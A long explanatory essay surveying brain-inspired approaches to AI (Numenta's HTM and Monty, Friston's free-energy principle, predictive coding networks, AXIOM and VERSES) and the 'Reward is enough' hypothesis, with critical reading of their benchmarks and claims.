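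Other forecasts failed. Cannell thought a successful design would probably be very similar to the brain, but transformers resemble it only loosely, in that they also route information, between words. For safety, he wanted developers to raise AI systems in simulated worlds without computers, so that they would not know they were in a simulation. Developers instead trained language models on the internet, which includes many discussions of AI and how to test it.

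A commenter under the essay objected that mental functions sit in much the same places in everyone, and that damage to one region can cause a lasting, specific disability such as face blindness. Cannell replied that brain damage also destroys what a person has learned, so face blindness fits either theory, which seems fair. The commenter's better point was that people learn to recognise things from far fewer examples than neural networks do, which suggests that people start with more built in.

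Another critic, in an exchange with Cannell from the same period, brought up IBM's Watson, which had beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson combined many specialised programs, and the critic expected a single deep network with the same computing resources to do worse. That was probably true in 2015. By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, a single network, could answer 71 per cent of the questions in TriviaQA, a standard trivia test, without looking anything up. Training it took an enormous amount of computation, so it did not strictly meet the critic's condition of equal resources. But the critic had also thought that nobody expected larger networks to be enough, and had predicted that progress would come from architectures designed around particular problems, whereas most of it came from larger networks.

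### Hawkins's sequence memory

Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot handheld computer, tried to copy the cortical circuit itself. His 2004 book *On Intelligence* made the ferret experiments widely known, and in March 2005 he announced a company, Numenta, to build machines on cortical principles. The computer scientist Peter Kassan responded that nobody could model a brain without a detailed chemical model of its synapses. He calculated that the human cortex was at least 600 billion times more complicated than any artificial network yet built. Later networks, which represented each connection by a single number, learned to translate and to write programs, so machines can evidently do these things without a chemical model, though a faithful copy of the cortex might still need one.

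Hawkins thought the cortex mainly stores sequences and uses them to predict what comes next. Numenta's main algorithm, hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), implements this with small columns of simulated cells.

1. An encoder turns the current input into a pattern in which about 2 per cent of the columns are active, typically 40 out of 2,048. Similar inputs activate many of the same columns.
2. Each column contains many cells, typically 32. They all respond to the same input, but each has different connections to cells in other columns. If enough of the cells that a given cell listens to have just fired, that cell becomes ready to fire. Being ready amounts to a prediction that its column will be active next.
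3. The next input arrives. In each active column, the cells that were ready fire first and silence the others. If none was ready, every cell in the column fires.
4. The algorithm strengthens connections that led to a correct prediction and weakens those that led to a wrong one. In a column that it failed to predict, it chooses one cell and connects it to cells that were active a moment earlier.

Suppose the algorithm has learned the sequences A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y. The letter B activates the same columns in both, but different cells within them, depending on whether A or X came first. Those cells prepare different cells for C, which preserve the context and predict D in the first sequence and Y in the second. Learning is local, with no error signal passing back through the network, and can continue indefinitely.

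To detect anomalies, the program checks how many of the active columns it failed to predict. If 40 columns become active and the program had predicted 30 of them, the raw score is 0.25. The program then compares recent scores with its usual ones, so that noisy data do not set off constant alarms. Numenta tested this on a benchmark of 58 data streams, such as server loads and machine temperatures. A perfect detector scores 100, one that never raises an alarm scores 0, and random alarms score 11. HTM scored about 70, about the same as the best entry in a public contest and well ahead of methods from Twitter and Etsy.

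Numenta had designed this benchmark itself. In 2021 Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh criticised several popular anomaly benchmarks, including this one, for poor labels. In the Numenta benchmark's record of New York taxi rides, the official labels mark five unusual events, but Wu and Keogh found at least seven more. A detector that correctly flags one of those extra events would lose points for a false alarm.

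Numenta also compared HTM with recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward. Yuwei Cui, Subutai Ahmad and Hawkins reported a test in 2016 that used the same taxi data, with each program predicting the number of passengers two and a half hours ahead. HTM was about as accurate as an LSTM (the standard recurrent network of the time) retrained every week. The researchers then altered the data, cutting weekday passengers by 20 per cent in the morning and adding 20 per cent late in the evening. HTM adjusted faster because it learned from each new record as it came in.

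HTM therefore worked well on steady streams of simple data. But by then recurrent networks could also translate between languages, and nobody had shown HTM doing anything comparable. Numenta itself later used its knowledge of sparse activity to make ordinary transformers run faster.

### Monty

Hawkins's later Thousand Brains Theory gives each column a larger role. It proposes that a single column learns models of whole objects by tracking where its small patch of eye or skin is on the object as the patch moves, and that thousands of columns with overlapping models reach agreement by voting. Numenta started the Thousand Brains Project to implement the theory. The project is now an independent non-profit with some funding from the Gates Foundation. It named its first system Monty, after Mountcastle.

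Monty's counterpart of a column is the learning module. It receives data on one point at a time, including the point's location, the directions in which the surface faces and curves, and details such as colour. During learning, the programmer supplies the object's identity and orientation. The module stores each observation at the matching position in a three-dimensional coordinate system for that object, so the finished model is a set of points with features attached.

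To recognise an object, the module tests many hypotheses at once. Each hypothesis consists of an object, a rotation and a position on the object, such as "the handle of a mug lying on its side". When the sensor moves two centimetres, the module moves the position in each hypothesis by the same distance, in the direction implied by that hypothesis's rotation. It then compares what the sensor detects with what the model has stored at that position. A match adds evidence for the hypothesis and a mismatch in surface orientation subtracts evidence, but a mismatch in colour never does. The module stops when one hypothesis has sufficiently more evidence than the others.

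Voting uses the known distance between two modules' sensors. If one module's hypothesis places its sensor on the rim of a mug, the module can calculate where on the mug the other sensor must be. The other module adds evidence to any of its own hypotheses that agree. Two modules that have both detected part of a mug therefore support each other only if their hypothesized positions are consistent.

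In *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), Leadholm, Clay and colleagues tested Monty on simulated versions of 77 household objects after it had seen each one from 14 angles.

| Test condition | Correct object | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar rotations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Familiar rotations, noisy sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations, noisy sensors | 88.1% | 6° |
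| New rotations, noisy sensors, everything blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The last row is impressive because many of the objects have similar shapes and Monty had never seen them in the wrong colour. Monty clearly relies on shape, whereas image networks tend to rely on texture.

In the voting experiment, Monty needed far fewer steps as the researchers added modules, with about the same accuracy. But it could stop as soon as any two modules had finished, however many there were. The fastest two of eight will usually finish sooner than the fastest two of two, so part of the reduction in steps would probably occur without voting. A single module can also do all the learning and recognition, so most of the results do not test whether repeating the module produces anything more general.

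### The comparison with vision transformers

Leadholm and colleagues compared Monty with vision transformers, which process a whole image at once. For this test, they kept Monty's sensor in one place so that it could not look behind objects. After one view of each object, Monty identified about 50 per cent of them in new rotations. A transformer trained from scratch identified about 30 per cent, and chance is 1.3 per cent. After eight views of each object, or 616 in total, Monty reached 88 per cent, although its estimates of rotation were off by 46 degrees on average. Only a transformer pretrained on 14 million images matched Monty's accuracy at naming objects, and that transformer was still worse at judging rotation.

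The researchers also trained both systems on one object at a time. Monty retained nearly everything, but the pretrained transformer overwrote what it had learned about earlier objects, a well-known problem called catastrophic forgetting.

The full learning run covered 1,078 views, 14 of each object. The most striking claim is that the transformers used more computation to learn the same objects, by the multiples shown in the table. The figure for fine-tuning alone follows from the researchers' own method of counting.

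| Transformer training included | Images processed | Computation relative to Monty |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only, 25 passes | 26,950 | 11,000 times |
| Training from scratch, 75 passes | 80,850 | 34,000 times |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 1.26 billion | 528 million times |

Pretraining accounts for nearly all of the largest figure, but a developer does it once and can reuse the result for thousands of other tasks. The fairer number for learning these objects is 11,000, which is still very large.

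The Thousand Brains Project's *Major Milestone Alert* said that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers". The paper is more careful and says that its main purpose is not to show Monty is superior to other learning systems. Monty has three-dimensional space built in. It measures its own movements exactly, and its programmers supplied the rules for rotating and comparing points. A transformer has to learn all of this from pictures, and in these tests it did so without the usual training on altered copies of each image. Monty does well because its built-in assumptions fit rigid objects in space, which is another example of Wolpert's point.

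It would be more informative to compare Monty with a system that has the same advantages. Robotics already has methods that recognise an object by tracking many guesses about position, and Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that Monty resembles them. The forgetting test also lacks such a comparison. A program could leave a pretrained network unchanged, store the network's description of each new object, and match later views to the nearest stored description. It would also forget little because, like Monty, it only adds entries.

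The computation Monty needs for recognition grows in proportion to the number of objects it knows. At present, recognizing 21,000 categories, the number in the transformer's pretraining data, would take roughly 270 times as much computation as recognizing 77. When a forum member asked about 21,000 categories, a member of the Thousand Brains Project guessed that one module would handle between 10 and 100 objects. The team expects future versions to merge models and to build objects out of shared parts.

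### After the first results

Monty has also worked outside simulation. At a hackathon in May 2025, the team connected it to an ultrasound probe, a drone and a LEGO robot. According to the Thousand Brains Project's *Robot Hackathon Presentations and Results*, the LEGO robot was the first version of Monty to move its own sensors in the real world, and it won with an "outstanding success rate".

Monty has done less well in some other tests. An undergraduate reported on the project's forum, in *Why is Monty showing poor rotation robustness in Omniglot tests*, that it recognised handwritten characters in their normal position but misclassified nearly all the rotated ones. The test was informal and the settings may be at fault, but handling rotation is supposed to be one of Monty's strengths.

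*Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) raises the more basic objection that Monty does not record the order in which it senses features. Moving from a smooth part over a curve to an edge therefore gives it the same evidence as moving back. This is harmless for a mug, which is the same in both directions, but it would matter for events such as a door opening or closing. The omission is also odd because Monty descends from the work of Hawkins, who had made the memory of sequences central to his theory of the cortex.

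The Thousand Brains Project has been working on some of these limits. Its *2025/10 - 2025 Q3 Review* (2025) lists objects made of other objects and how objects behave among the project's priorities for 2025. Its *2026/04 - Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026) lists better modelling of composite objects, a prototype sensor for flat images, and a prototype link to the physics simulator MuJoCo. At a December 2025 presentation, covered in its *2025/12 - Meet Monty 2026* (2025), audience members asked how soon Monty would learn language and how it would come to plan and think abstractly. The theory holds that columns handle mathematics and society with the same kind of map they use for a coffee mug, but the published tests have covered only physical objects.

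## The free-energy principle and active inference

Jeff Hawkins thought the main job of the cortex was to predict, and in the 2000s the neuroscientist Karl Friston built a much broader theory on a similar idea. According to his free-energy principle, living things persist by minimizing a single quantity, variational free energy, and perception, learning and action are all ways of lowering it. Active inference is the part of the theory that deals with action. The principle is a claim about the objective that living things minimize, so it could be true whether or not the cortex repeats one circuit.

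### Variational free energy

Suppose an agent has a model of how hidden states of the world, s, lead to observations, o. The surprise of an observation is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability the model gave it. This is the code length from the compression theory, in nats instead of bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). To calculate it, the agent has to add up the joint probability p(o, s) for every hidden state that could have produced the observation. If the hidden state consists of 100 unknown yes-or-no facts, the sum has about 10<sup>30</sup> terms.

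Free energy offers a way around this. The agent starts with a provisional belief q(s), which gives each hidden state a probability, and calculates

F = Σ<sub>s</sub> q(s) [ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

Here p(o, s) is the probability of the state and the observation together. It equals p(o) times p(s | o), the correct posterior, which is the belief that Bayes' rule would give after the observation. Substituting this splits F into two parts:

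F = −ln p(o) + Σ<sub>s</sub> q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s | o)]

The first part is the surprise, which does not depend on the belief. The second measures the gap between the belief and the correct posterior. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so F is never lower than the surprise. An agent that adjusts q to lower F therefore moves towards the correct posterior without having to know it. In practice q has a simple form, such as one that treats the unknown facts as independent. This makes the sum manageable, but it can prevent q from ever matching the correct posterior.

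For example, someone indoors thinks the chance of rain is 0.5. A visitor then arrives in a wet coat. The probability of a wet coat is 0.8 if it is raining and 0.2 if it is not. Its overall probability is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the surprise is 0.693 nats. The correct posterior probability of rain is 0.8.

| Belief that it is raining | Surprise | Gap | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
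| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 |
| 0.6 | 0.693 | 0.105 | 0.798 |
| 0.7 | 0.693 | 0.028 | 0.721 |
| 0.8 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.037 | 0.730 |
| 1.0 | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 |

In this example, complete certainty leaves free energy exactly as high as ignoring the coat does. Once the belief reaches 0.8, changing it further cannot lower the free energy. The agent can still improve its model, so that similar observations surprise it less in future, or act to bring about different observations.

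### Expected free energy

An agent that plans has to forecast what it will observe. In active inference, it chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, G, which is usually defined as minus the sum of two terms. The first is the expected log-probability of the outcomes under the agent's preferences, which are expressed as probabilities. The second is the expected information gain, meaning how much the agent expects its beliefs to change.

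Suppose an agent prefers to be paid, and expresses this as a probability of 0.9 for payment and 0.1 for no payment. The agent knows that lever A pays half the time. Lever B either always pays or never pays, and the agent considers these equally likely. Each lever has an even chance of paying on the next pull, so the first term is 0.5 ln 0.9 + 0.5 ln 0.1 = −1.204 for both. But one pull of B reveals whether it always or never pays, a gain of 0.693 nats, while the agent learns nothing from pulling A. G is therefore 1.204 for A and 0.511 for B, so the agent tries B first. It keeps pulling B if B pays and switches to A otherwise.

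This is an attractive account of curiosity, but the information term does not follow from variational free energy as directly as the name suggests. In a 2020 paper, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley derived what they considered the natural extension of free energy to future observations and found that it discourages exploration, so curiosity seems to be an additional assumption.

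The first term also doesn't distinguish active inference from reward maximisation, its main rival as an account of action. Any reward can be rewritten as a preference by making each outcome's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, and the first term then equals the expected reward minus a constant. Only the second term separates the two accounts, and that difference is limited because a reward maximiser that plans far enough ahead would also try lever B.

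### The principle and the process theories

Friston accepts that the free-energy principle cannot be falsified. In a 2018 interview he compared it to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics and said that one can only ask whether a particular system conforms to it. Experiments can, however, refute process theories, which specify how a brain might lower its free energy.

The best-known process theory is predictive coding. Higher areas of the cortex send predictions down to lower ones, which send back only the errors. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard trained a small network of this kind on photographs. Some of its units responded strongly to a short bar but weakly to a longer one, as many cells in visual cortex do. They proposed that because long lines are common in natural scenes, the higher level predicts the rest of the line, leaving little error to send back. Experiments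 could refute a theory like this, for example if recordings showed no cells that signal errors.

The distinction is reasonable, but it limits how much experiments can support the principle. If predictive coding turned out to be wrong, a defender could keep the principle and look for another process theory, so confirming predictive coding wouldn't strongly support the principle either. Domingos's hypothesis had the same weakness.

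Mathematicians can check whether living things satisfy the assumptions used to derive the principle. Miguel Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley examined some of the simplest possible systems in 2021 and found that the required conditions held only for a very narrow range of settings. Living systems would usually fall outside that range, because the ways they sense the world and act on it are not symmetrical. This result casts doubt on the claim that the principle covers all living things, but it does not refute predictive coding.

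### The dark room

If animals try to avoid surprise, why don't they find a dark, quiet room and stay there? Nothing in such a room is hard to predict.

Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered in 2012 that surprise depends on the animal's model. An animal that evolved to eat assigns a high probability to being fed. With the numbers from the lever example, being fed has a surprise of 0.105 nats and being hungry 2.303. Unpredictable sights and sounds in a noisy place with food might add 0.7 nats, but being there would still be far less surprising than starving in the dark. Expected free energy adds a second reason to leave the dark, since an unexplored place offers information.

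The reply works, but most of the explanation then depends on the animal's built-in expectations. On this account, a person leaves the room because they expect food and company, while a mole stays underground because it expects darkness. Unless researchers can measure these expectations independently of the behaviour, the theory can accommodate either result. "Expecting" to be fed also means something close to wanting food here, since a starving animal does not settle down by lowering its estimate of how often it eats.

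### An old training objective

Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues trained neural networks by minimising free energy in the 1990s, before Friston applied it to the brain. The negative of free energy is the evidence lower bound, which researchers maximise to train variational autoencoders, a type of network that generates images and other data. An ordinary language model has no separate belief about hidden states, so the second part of the formula disappears and its free energy is the surprise of the text, which is its pretraining loss.

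In that sense scaled deep learning already minimises free energy, so the objective alone cannot show that Friston's theory is a better guide to building intelligent machines. The success of deep learning does not confirm the theory either, since engineers did not take the objective from it. The theory can still predict how a system should lower its free energy and how it should act. Two of these predictions are easy enough to test on computers. One is that deep networks can learn from local prediction errors. The other is that an agent with explicit beliefs about the world, and a drive to improve them, will learn from less experience.

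### Predictive coding networks

Backpropagation carries information about the final error back through the whole network, and most neuroscientists doubt that brains can do exactly this. In a predictive coding network, each layer needs information only from neighbouring layers. The usual version for machine learning reverses the direction of predictions, so they run from input to output.

1. The network passes an input forward. Each layer's activity starts out equal to the prediction from the layer before it, so all the internal errors are zero.
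2. The program fixes the output layer at the correct answer, which creates an error there.
3. Over many small steps, each layer adjusts its activity to reduce the sum of all the squared errors. It uses only its own error and the next layer's.
4. When the activities have settled, each layer changes its weights to reduce the error that remains.

The sum of squared errors is a special case of variational free energy. In the full theory, the brain also continually adjusts the precision of each error, a weight that reflects how reliable the signal is. *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters* (2026) notes that most deep predictive coding networks fix every precision at one. Most experiments with these networks therefore leave out a central part of Friston's account.

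Step 3 causes trouble in deep networks. In *ePC*, Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to the step size, which multiplies the signal each time it moves back a layer. With a typical step size of 0.1, the first signal to arrive eight layers back is a hundred-millionth of its original strength, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to register. The early layers may never begin to learn, even though their activities appear to have settled.

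In *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on accuracy. Their networks classified small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200.

| Layers | Images | Backpropagation | Standard predictive coding | With two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | CIFAR-10 | 89.4% | 88.0% | 89.5% |
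| 7 | CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 84.6% | 90.1% |
| 10 | CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 72.8% | 92.1% |
| 15 | Tiny ImageNet | 44.5% | 23.0% | 42.5% |

Backpropagation improved with depth on CIFAR-10, while standard predictive coding lost 15 points. With two changes and modified normalisation, a 15-layer predictive coding network reached 53.0 per cent, against 53.2 for backpropagation. The first change gives each layer a burst of high precision when the signal first reaches it. The second calculates weight updates from the predictions made in step 1, so the network has to store those predictions.

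Using precision counts in the theory's favour, because the researchers took the idea from neuroscience and it helped. But they set the schedule of bursts by hand instead of letting the network find it by minimising free energy, and they concede that storing the early predictions makes the method less like a brain.

Other researchers have trained much deeper networks on easier tasks. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, trained 128-layer networks to about 98 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits, using a weight-scaling method that deep-learning theorists had developed for backpropagation. Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026), in *Error Highways*, argue that this depth is partly illusory, because the networks have shortcuts that carry a copy of the input past the middle layers, which hardly learn. Their method removes the shortcuts and sends the output error directly to selected hidden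 layers. It also trains 128-layer networks on simple images.

Goemaere and colleagues rewrote the calculation so that the program adjusts the errors rather than the activities. This reaches the same final state up to a thousand times faster and performs about as well as backpropagation. However, the learning is no longer local, because each step of the calculation now uses backpropagation, as *Error-Based Bidirectional Predictive Coding Enables Deep, 4-Bit Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) also explains.

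Seely and Gould (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding*, kept learning local by giving each layer a running total of its past errors. Their networks matched backpropagation at every depth up to 128 layers on small images of clothing, but fell short of it with a standard 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. In *A Study of Hidden-State Optimization Order in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026), changing the order in which the layers settle raised a simple network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.7 to 51.4 per cent, compared with 51.0 per cent for backpropagation.

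An October 2025 thesis, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, described the main challenge as training networks of more than ten layers on large datasets such as ImageNet. In June 2026, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier came close to that in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, with a ten-layer network trained on all 1.28 million images. The right label was missing from the network's top five guesses for 13.2 per cent of test images, compared with 12.2 per cent for the same network trained by backpropagation. They nudged the output slightly towards the correct answer and slightly away from it, then compared the two results, instead of fixing the output at the correct answer. As the nudge shrinks, the weight changes approach those of backpropagation.

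This progress makes it more plausible that a brain could learn in a comparable way. The result is modest by the standards of deep learning, since AlexNet, which made deep learning famous in 2012, had an error of 15.3 per cent on the same measure. Nobody has trained anything like a large language model by this method.

The successful repairs also tend to make predictive coding more like backpropagation, which weakens the case for using it on ordinary computers. Supporters think it has an advantage when a network learns one thing after another, because letting the activities settle first reduces interference with older knowledge. Seely and Gould acknowledge that their method loses this property when it converges fully to backpropagation. Supporters also hope for analogue chips whose physics would do the settling using little energy, but such hardware does not exist yet.

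### AXIOM

In *AXIOM* (2025), researchers at the company VERSES and several universities tested the other prediction. Their program, AXIOM, learns simple video games from the screen without a neural network or gradient descent. Each of the program's four parts sorts its data into clusters.

1. The first groups the pixels of each frame into objects with a position, colour and size.
2. The second sorts the objects into types, so that what the program learns about one ball applies to other balls.
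3. The third stores a library of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing.
4. The fourth predicts which motion and which reward will come next, given the object's type and position, the nearest other object and the player's action.

Each part adds a cluster when the existing ones explain a new observation too poorly. Every 500 frames, the program also tries to merge clusters in the fourth part. If a ball has hit the bottom of the screen in several places and cost the player a point each time, merging those events produces a general rule about the bottom of the screen. To choose an action, AXIOM simulates possible futures and picks the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy. (The paper's printed formula has a minus sign that would penalise information gain, but its text makes clear that the agent seeks information.)

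The researchers gave AXIOM 10,000 steps in each of ten games. They compared it with BBF and DreamerV3, two deep reinforcement-learning systems that learn from relatively little experience. DreamerV3 trains a neural network to simulate the game. The table gives each system's average total reward over ten runs, and also includes a version of AXIOM that ignores information gain.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
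|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM beat both rivals in six games, by a wide margin in Gold and Hunt. The paper describes it as better than or on a par with them in every game, but its average was below both rivals' averages in Cross and Drive.

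The second column, which matters most for the theory, shows that AXIOM did better on average in eight of the ten games without information gain. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so they do not show that curiosity is harmful, but they give little sign that it helps over 10,000 steps. By contrast, disabling cluster merging cut the score from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. AXIOM's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from its model of objects, which a reward maximiser could use just as well.

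AXIOM also needed less computation than DreamerV3. The totals below follow from the times the researchers measured on one A100 GPU.

| System | Parameters | Learning, per step | Planning, per step | Total for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXIOM | 0.3–1.6 million | 18 ms | 252–534 ms | 45–92 minutes |
| BBF | 6.5 million | 135 ms | none | 23 minutes |
| DreamerV3 | 420 million | 221 ms | 823 ms | 2.9 hours |

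The difference in size is enormous, but running time differs only by a factor of two to four, and BBF was faster than either.

AXIOM's developers also designed the benchmark, with help from a language model. Every game consists of single-coloured shapes that move along smooth paths and occasionally interact, which matches almost exactly the assumptions built into AXIOM's four parts. The deep-learning systems had to learn from pixels that there are objects. When the researchers checked the games in which the deep-learning systems seemed to do no better than chance, they found that these systems improved with more steps. They also acknowledge that people engineered AXIOM's assumptions, and that it would need a way to discover such assumptions itself to handle Atari games or Minecraft.

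ARC-AGI-3 would be a fairer test, because its puzzles are also interactive and visually simple but were not designed around AXIOM. AXIOM does not appear to have a published score on it. The results so far are good evidence that the right built-in assumptions let a system learn from much less experience, as they did for Monty, but weak evidence for active inference as a general method.

### VERSES

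Gabriel René and Dan Mapes founded VERSES in 2018, and Friston later became its chief scientist. In December 2023 the company published an open letter as a full-page newspaper advertisement, asking OpenAI to honour a promise in its charter. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did.

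A year later VERSES reported that its product, Genius, had solved 100 out of 100 games of Mastermind, much faster and more cheaply than OpenAI's o1-preview. In Mastermind, a player has to guess a hidden code of coloured pegs. The game was a weak test of general intelligence, because Donald Knuth had published a method in 1977 that solves the standard version in at most five guesses.

The company was already very short of money when David Scott became interim chief executive in February 2026. It spent four months trying to raise funds, merge or sell assets, but failed. On 18 June VERSES AI (2026) announced that it would end its AI research and development and look for other business opportunities. It cited its limited capital, conditions in the capital markets, the state of its product development and the time it would take to earn revenue. It also accepted Friston's resignation but gave no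 reason for it. Two other executives resigned over disagreements with the board about matters including unpaid wages.

The failure of VERSES is almost no evidence about whether brains minimise free energy, since a company can fail even if its theory is correct. It is slightly stronger evidence against active inference as a way to build machines, because the company would probably have found it easier to raise money if the method had shown a large and obvious advantage on tasks that customers cared about. But investors also turn down good ideas, and VERSES always had far fewer resources than the leading AI companies, so this is much weaker evidence than a fair comparison on a neutral benchmark would be. Other researchers can still make that comparison because AXIOM's training code is public.

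## Intelligence as reward maximisation

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) is the boldest statement of reward maximisation, the main rival to active inference as an account of action. In it, four reinforcement-learning researchers at DeepMind proposed that intelligence, in all its forms, is a means of getting as much reward as possible. On this view, an agent does not need separate goals for perception, language and social skill, because it acquires these abilities while pursuing reward.

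The main example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger. To do that, it has to recognise good nuts, carry them, choose hiding places, remember those places and bluff other squirrels that might steal from it.

### The hypothesis and the conjecture

A reward is a single number that the agent receives at each step, and the agent's goal is to maximise the total.

1. The natural world is so complex that an agent needs many different abilities to collect a lot of reward in it.
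2. An agent that does collect a lot of reward there must therefore have those abilities.
3. Almost any reward would have this effect. An agent that earns a point for each round pebble might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent new tools and eventually run a pebble company.
4. An agent can learn to collect reward by trial and error, so a powerful enough learner in a rich enough environment would become generally intelligent.

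The claim that maximising reward requires these abilities is a hypothesis at the objective level. Course slides from McGill University, where co-author Doina Precup is a professor, present it as a thought experiment about a single way of stating the whole problem. The claim that trial and error would produce the abilities is a separate conjecture at the procedure level. Neither claim specifies a mechanism, so the finished agent could be a collection of unrelated tricks, as long as they earned reward.

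The first step is probably the weakest, because bacteria live in the same complex world as people and reproduce extremely well without language or planning. A defender could reply that a bacterium has too little machinery to do better, and Silver and colleagues do assume that every agent has limited capacity. But then, besides a rich environment, the agent needs a lot of capacity and a way of learning that does not settle for a simple strategy that already works fairly well.

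### AlphaZero, MuZero and self-play

The paper's main evidence was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). Its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems and had trouble combining the results, but AlphaZero learned them together by playing against itself.

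1. A neural network with random weights looks at a position. It outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of who will win.
2. Before each move, the program searches ahead, using the network to decide which continuations to explore. The search usually finds better moves than the network suggests by itself.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its forecasts come closer to the actual results.
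5. The improved network plays the next games.

A program that plays against itself has an opponent that improves at the same rate, so the games stay hard enough to learn from. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips.

AlphaZero's search relied on the exact rules of the game. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, learned a model that predicted rewards, good moves and likely results, and used it to look ahead. It matched or beat AlphaZero at the three board games and set a record average score on 57 Atari video games.

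These programs are strong evidence that one learning procedure can produce very different skills. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go. Games also have a fast simulator and an undisputed winner, which most real-world tasks lack. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that their examples were far narrower than the environments animals face.

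### Can a single number express every goal?

Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in the journal article *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent should receive a separate reward for each objective. Suppose a robot has one plan that scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another that scores 0 and 10, and a third that scores 4 and 4. Many people would choose the third. A robot that maximises a weighted average of the two scores never would, because whatever the weights, one of the first two plans averages at least 5 and the third averages 4.

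Using the lower of the two scores as the reward solves this. The balanced plan then gets the highest reward, so a single number can express the preference. But somebody has to choose the right formula, and an agent that has learned only from the combined number may have to relearn a lot if its users change their priorities. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, therefore treat the problem as one of safety as well as intelligence.

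Some goals cannot be expressed by a simple reward. Suppose an agent must turn the same way, left or right, at each of two junctions. If the reward depends only on the junction and the turn, the total for left-left and right-right equals the total for left-right and right-left, so the two correct routes cannot both earn more than the two wrong ones. David Abel and colleagues, including Precup and Satinder Singh, studied limits of this kind in 2021. In this example, the problem can be solved by letting the reward depend on the earlier turn too, which the definition in "Reward is enough" allows.

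Silver and colleagues also reply more directly, by separating their hypothesis from the older claim that rewards can represent all goals. Their hypothesis requires only that pursuing some simple goal would produce intelligence. This answers the objection as it applies to the emergence of intelligence, but it does not help anyone who wants the resulting agent to pursue a particular goal.

### How long would learning take?

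Steven Byrnes's essay *Reward Is Not Enough* describes a designer who has to choose a reward that will teach a bird to sing. Rewarding good songs can discourage practice, because the bird also decides how to divide its time between practising and looking for food. A beginner sings badly, earns little from practice and goes off to forage, although it needs the practice most. Byrnes's solution is to give the part of the brain that controls singing its own reward signal.

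A single reward for the number of surviving offspring would, in principle, favour both good singing and enough practice. But the bird would receive it months later, as one value for an enormous number of decisions, and would die long before working out which of them had mattered.

Silver and colleagues offered no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. In their own field, MuZero's record Atari scores had already taken 20 billion frames per game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play.

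Language is much harder to learn this way. If a network with random weights chooses among 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token sentence is about 1 in 10<sup>47</sup>. Even if a billion billion sentences would earn the reward, it would need about 10<sup>29</sup> tries, on average, to find one. An agent could start by babbling and earn smaller rewards along the way, as children do, but somebody would have to supply those rewards or an environment that provides them. The hypothesis can therefore be true even if the conjecture fails for any agent that people could afford to train.

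### Could the hypothesis fail?

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He complained that its proponents kept asserting that reward was enough without offering specific evidence. One can describe any behaviour as maximising some reward by inventing a reward for it.

Silver and colleagues anticipated this and said they were making a stronger claim, that abilities would arise from rewards nobody had designed to produce them. This makes the hypothesis less trivial, but much of its plausibility still comes from how its terms are defined. If an environment "demands" an ability only when an agent cannot maximise reward without it, then any agent that maximises reward has that ability by definition. And if an agent lacks language, a defender can conclude that its environment was not rich enough.

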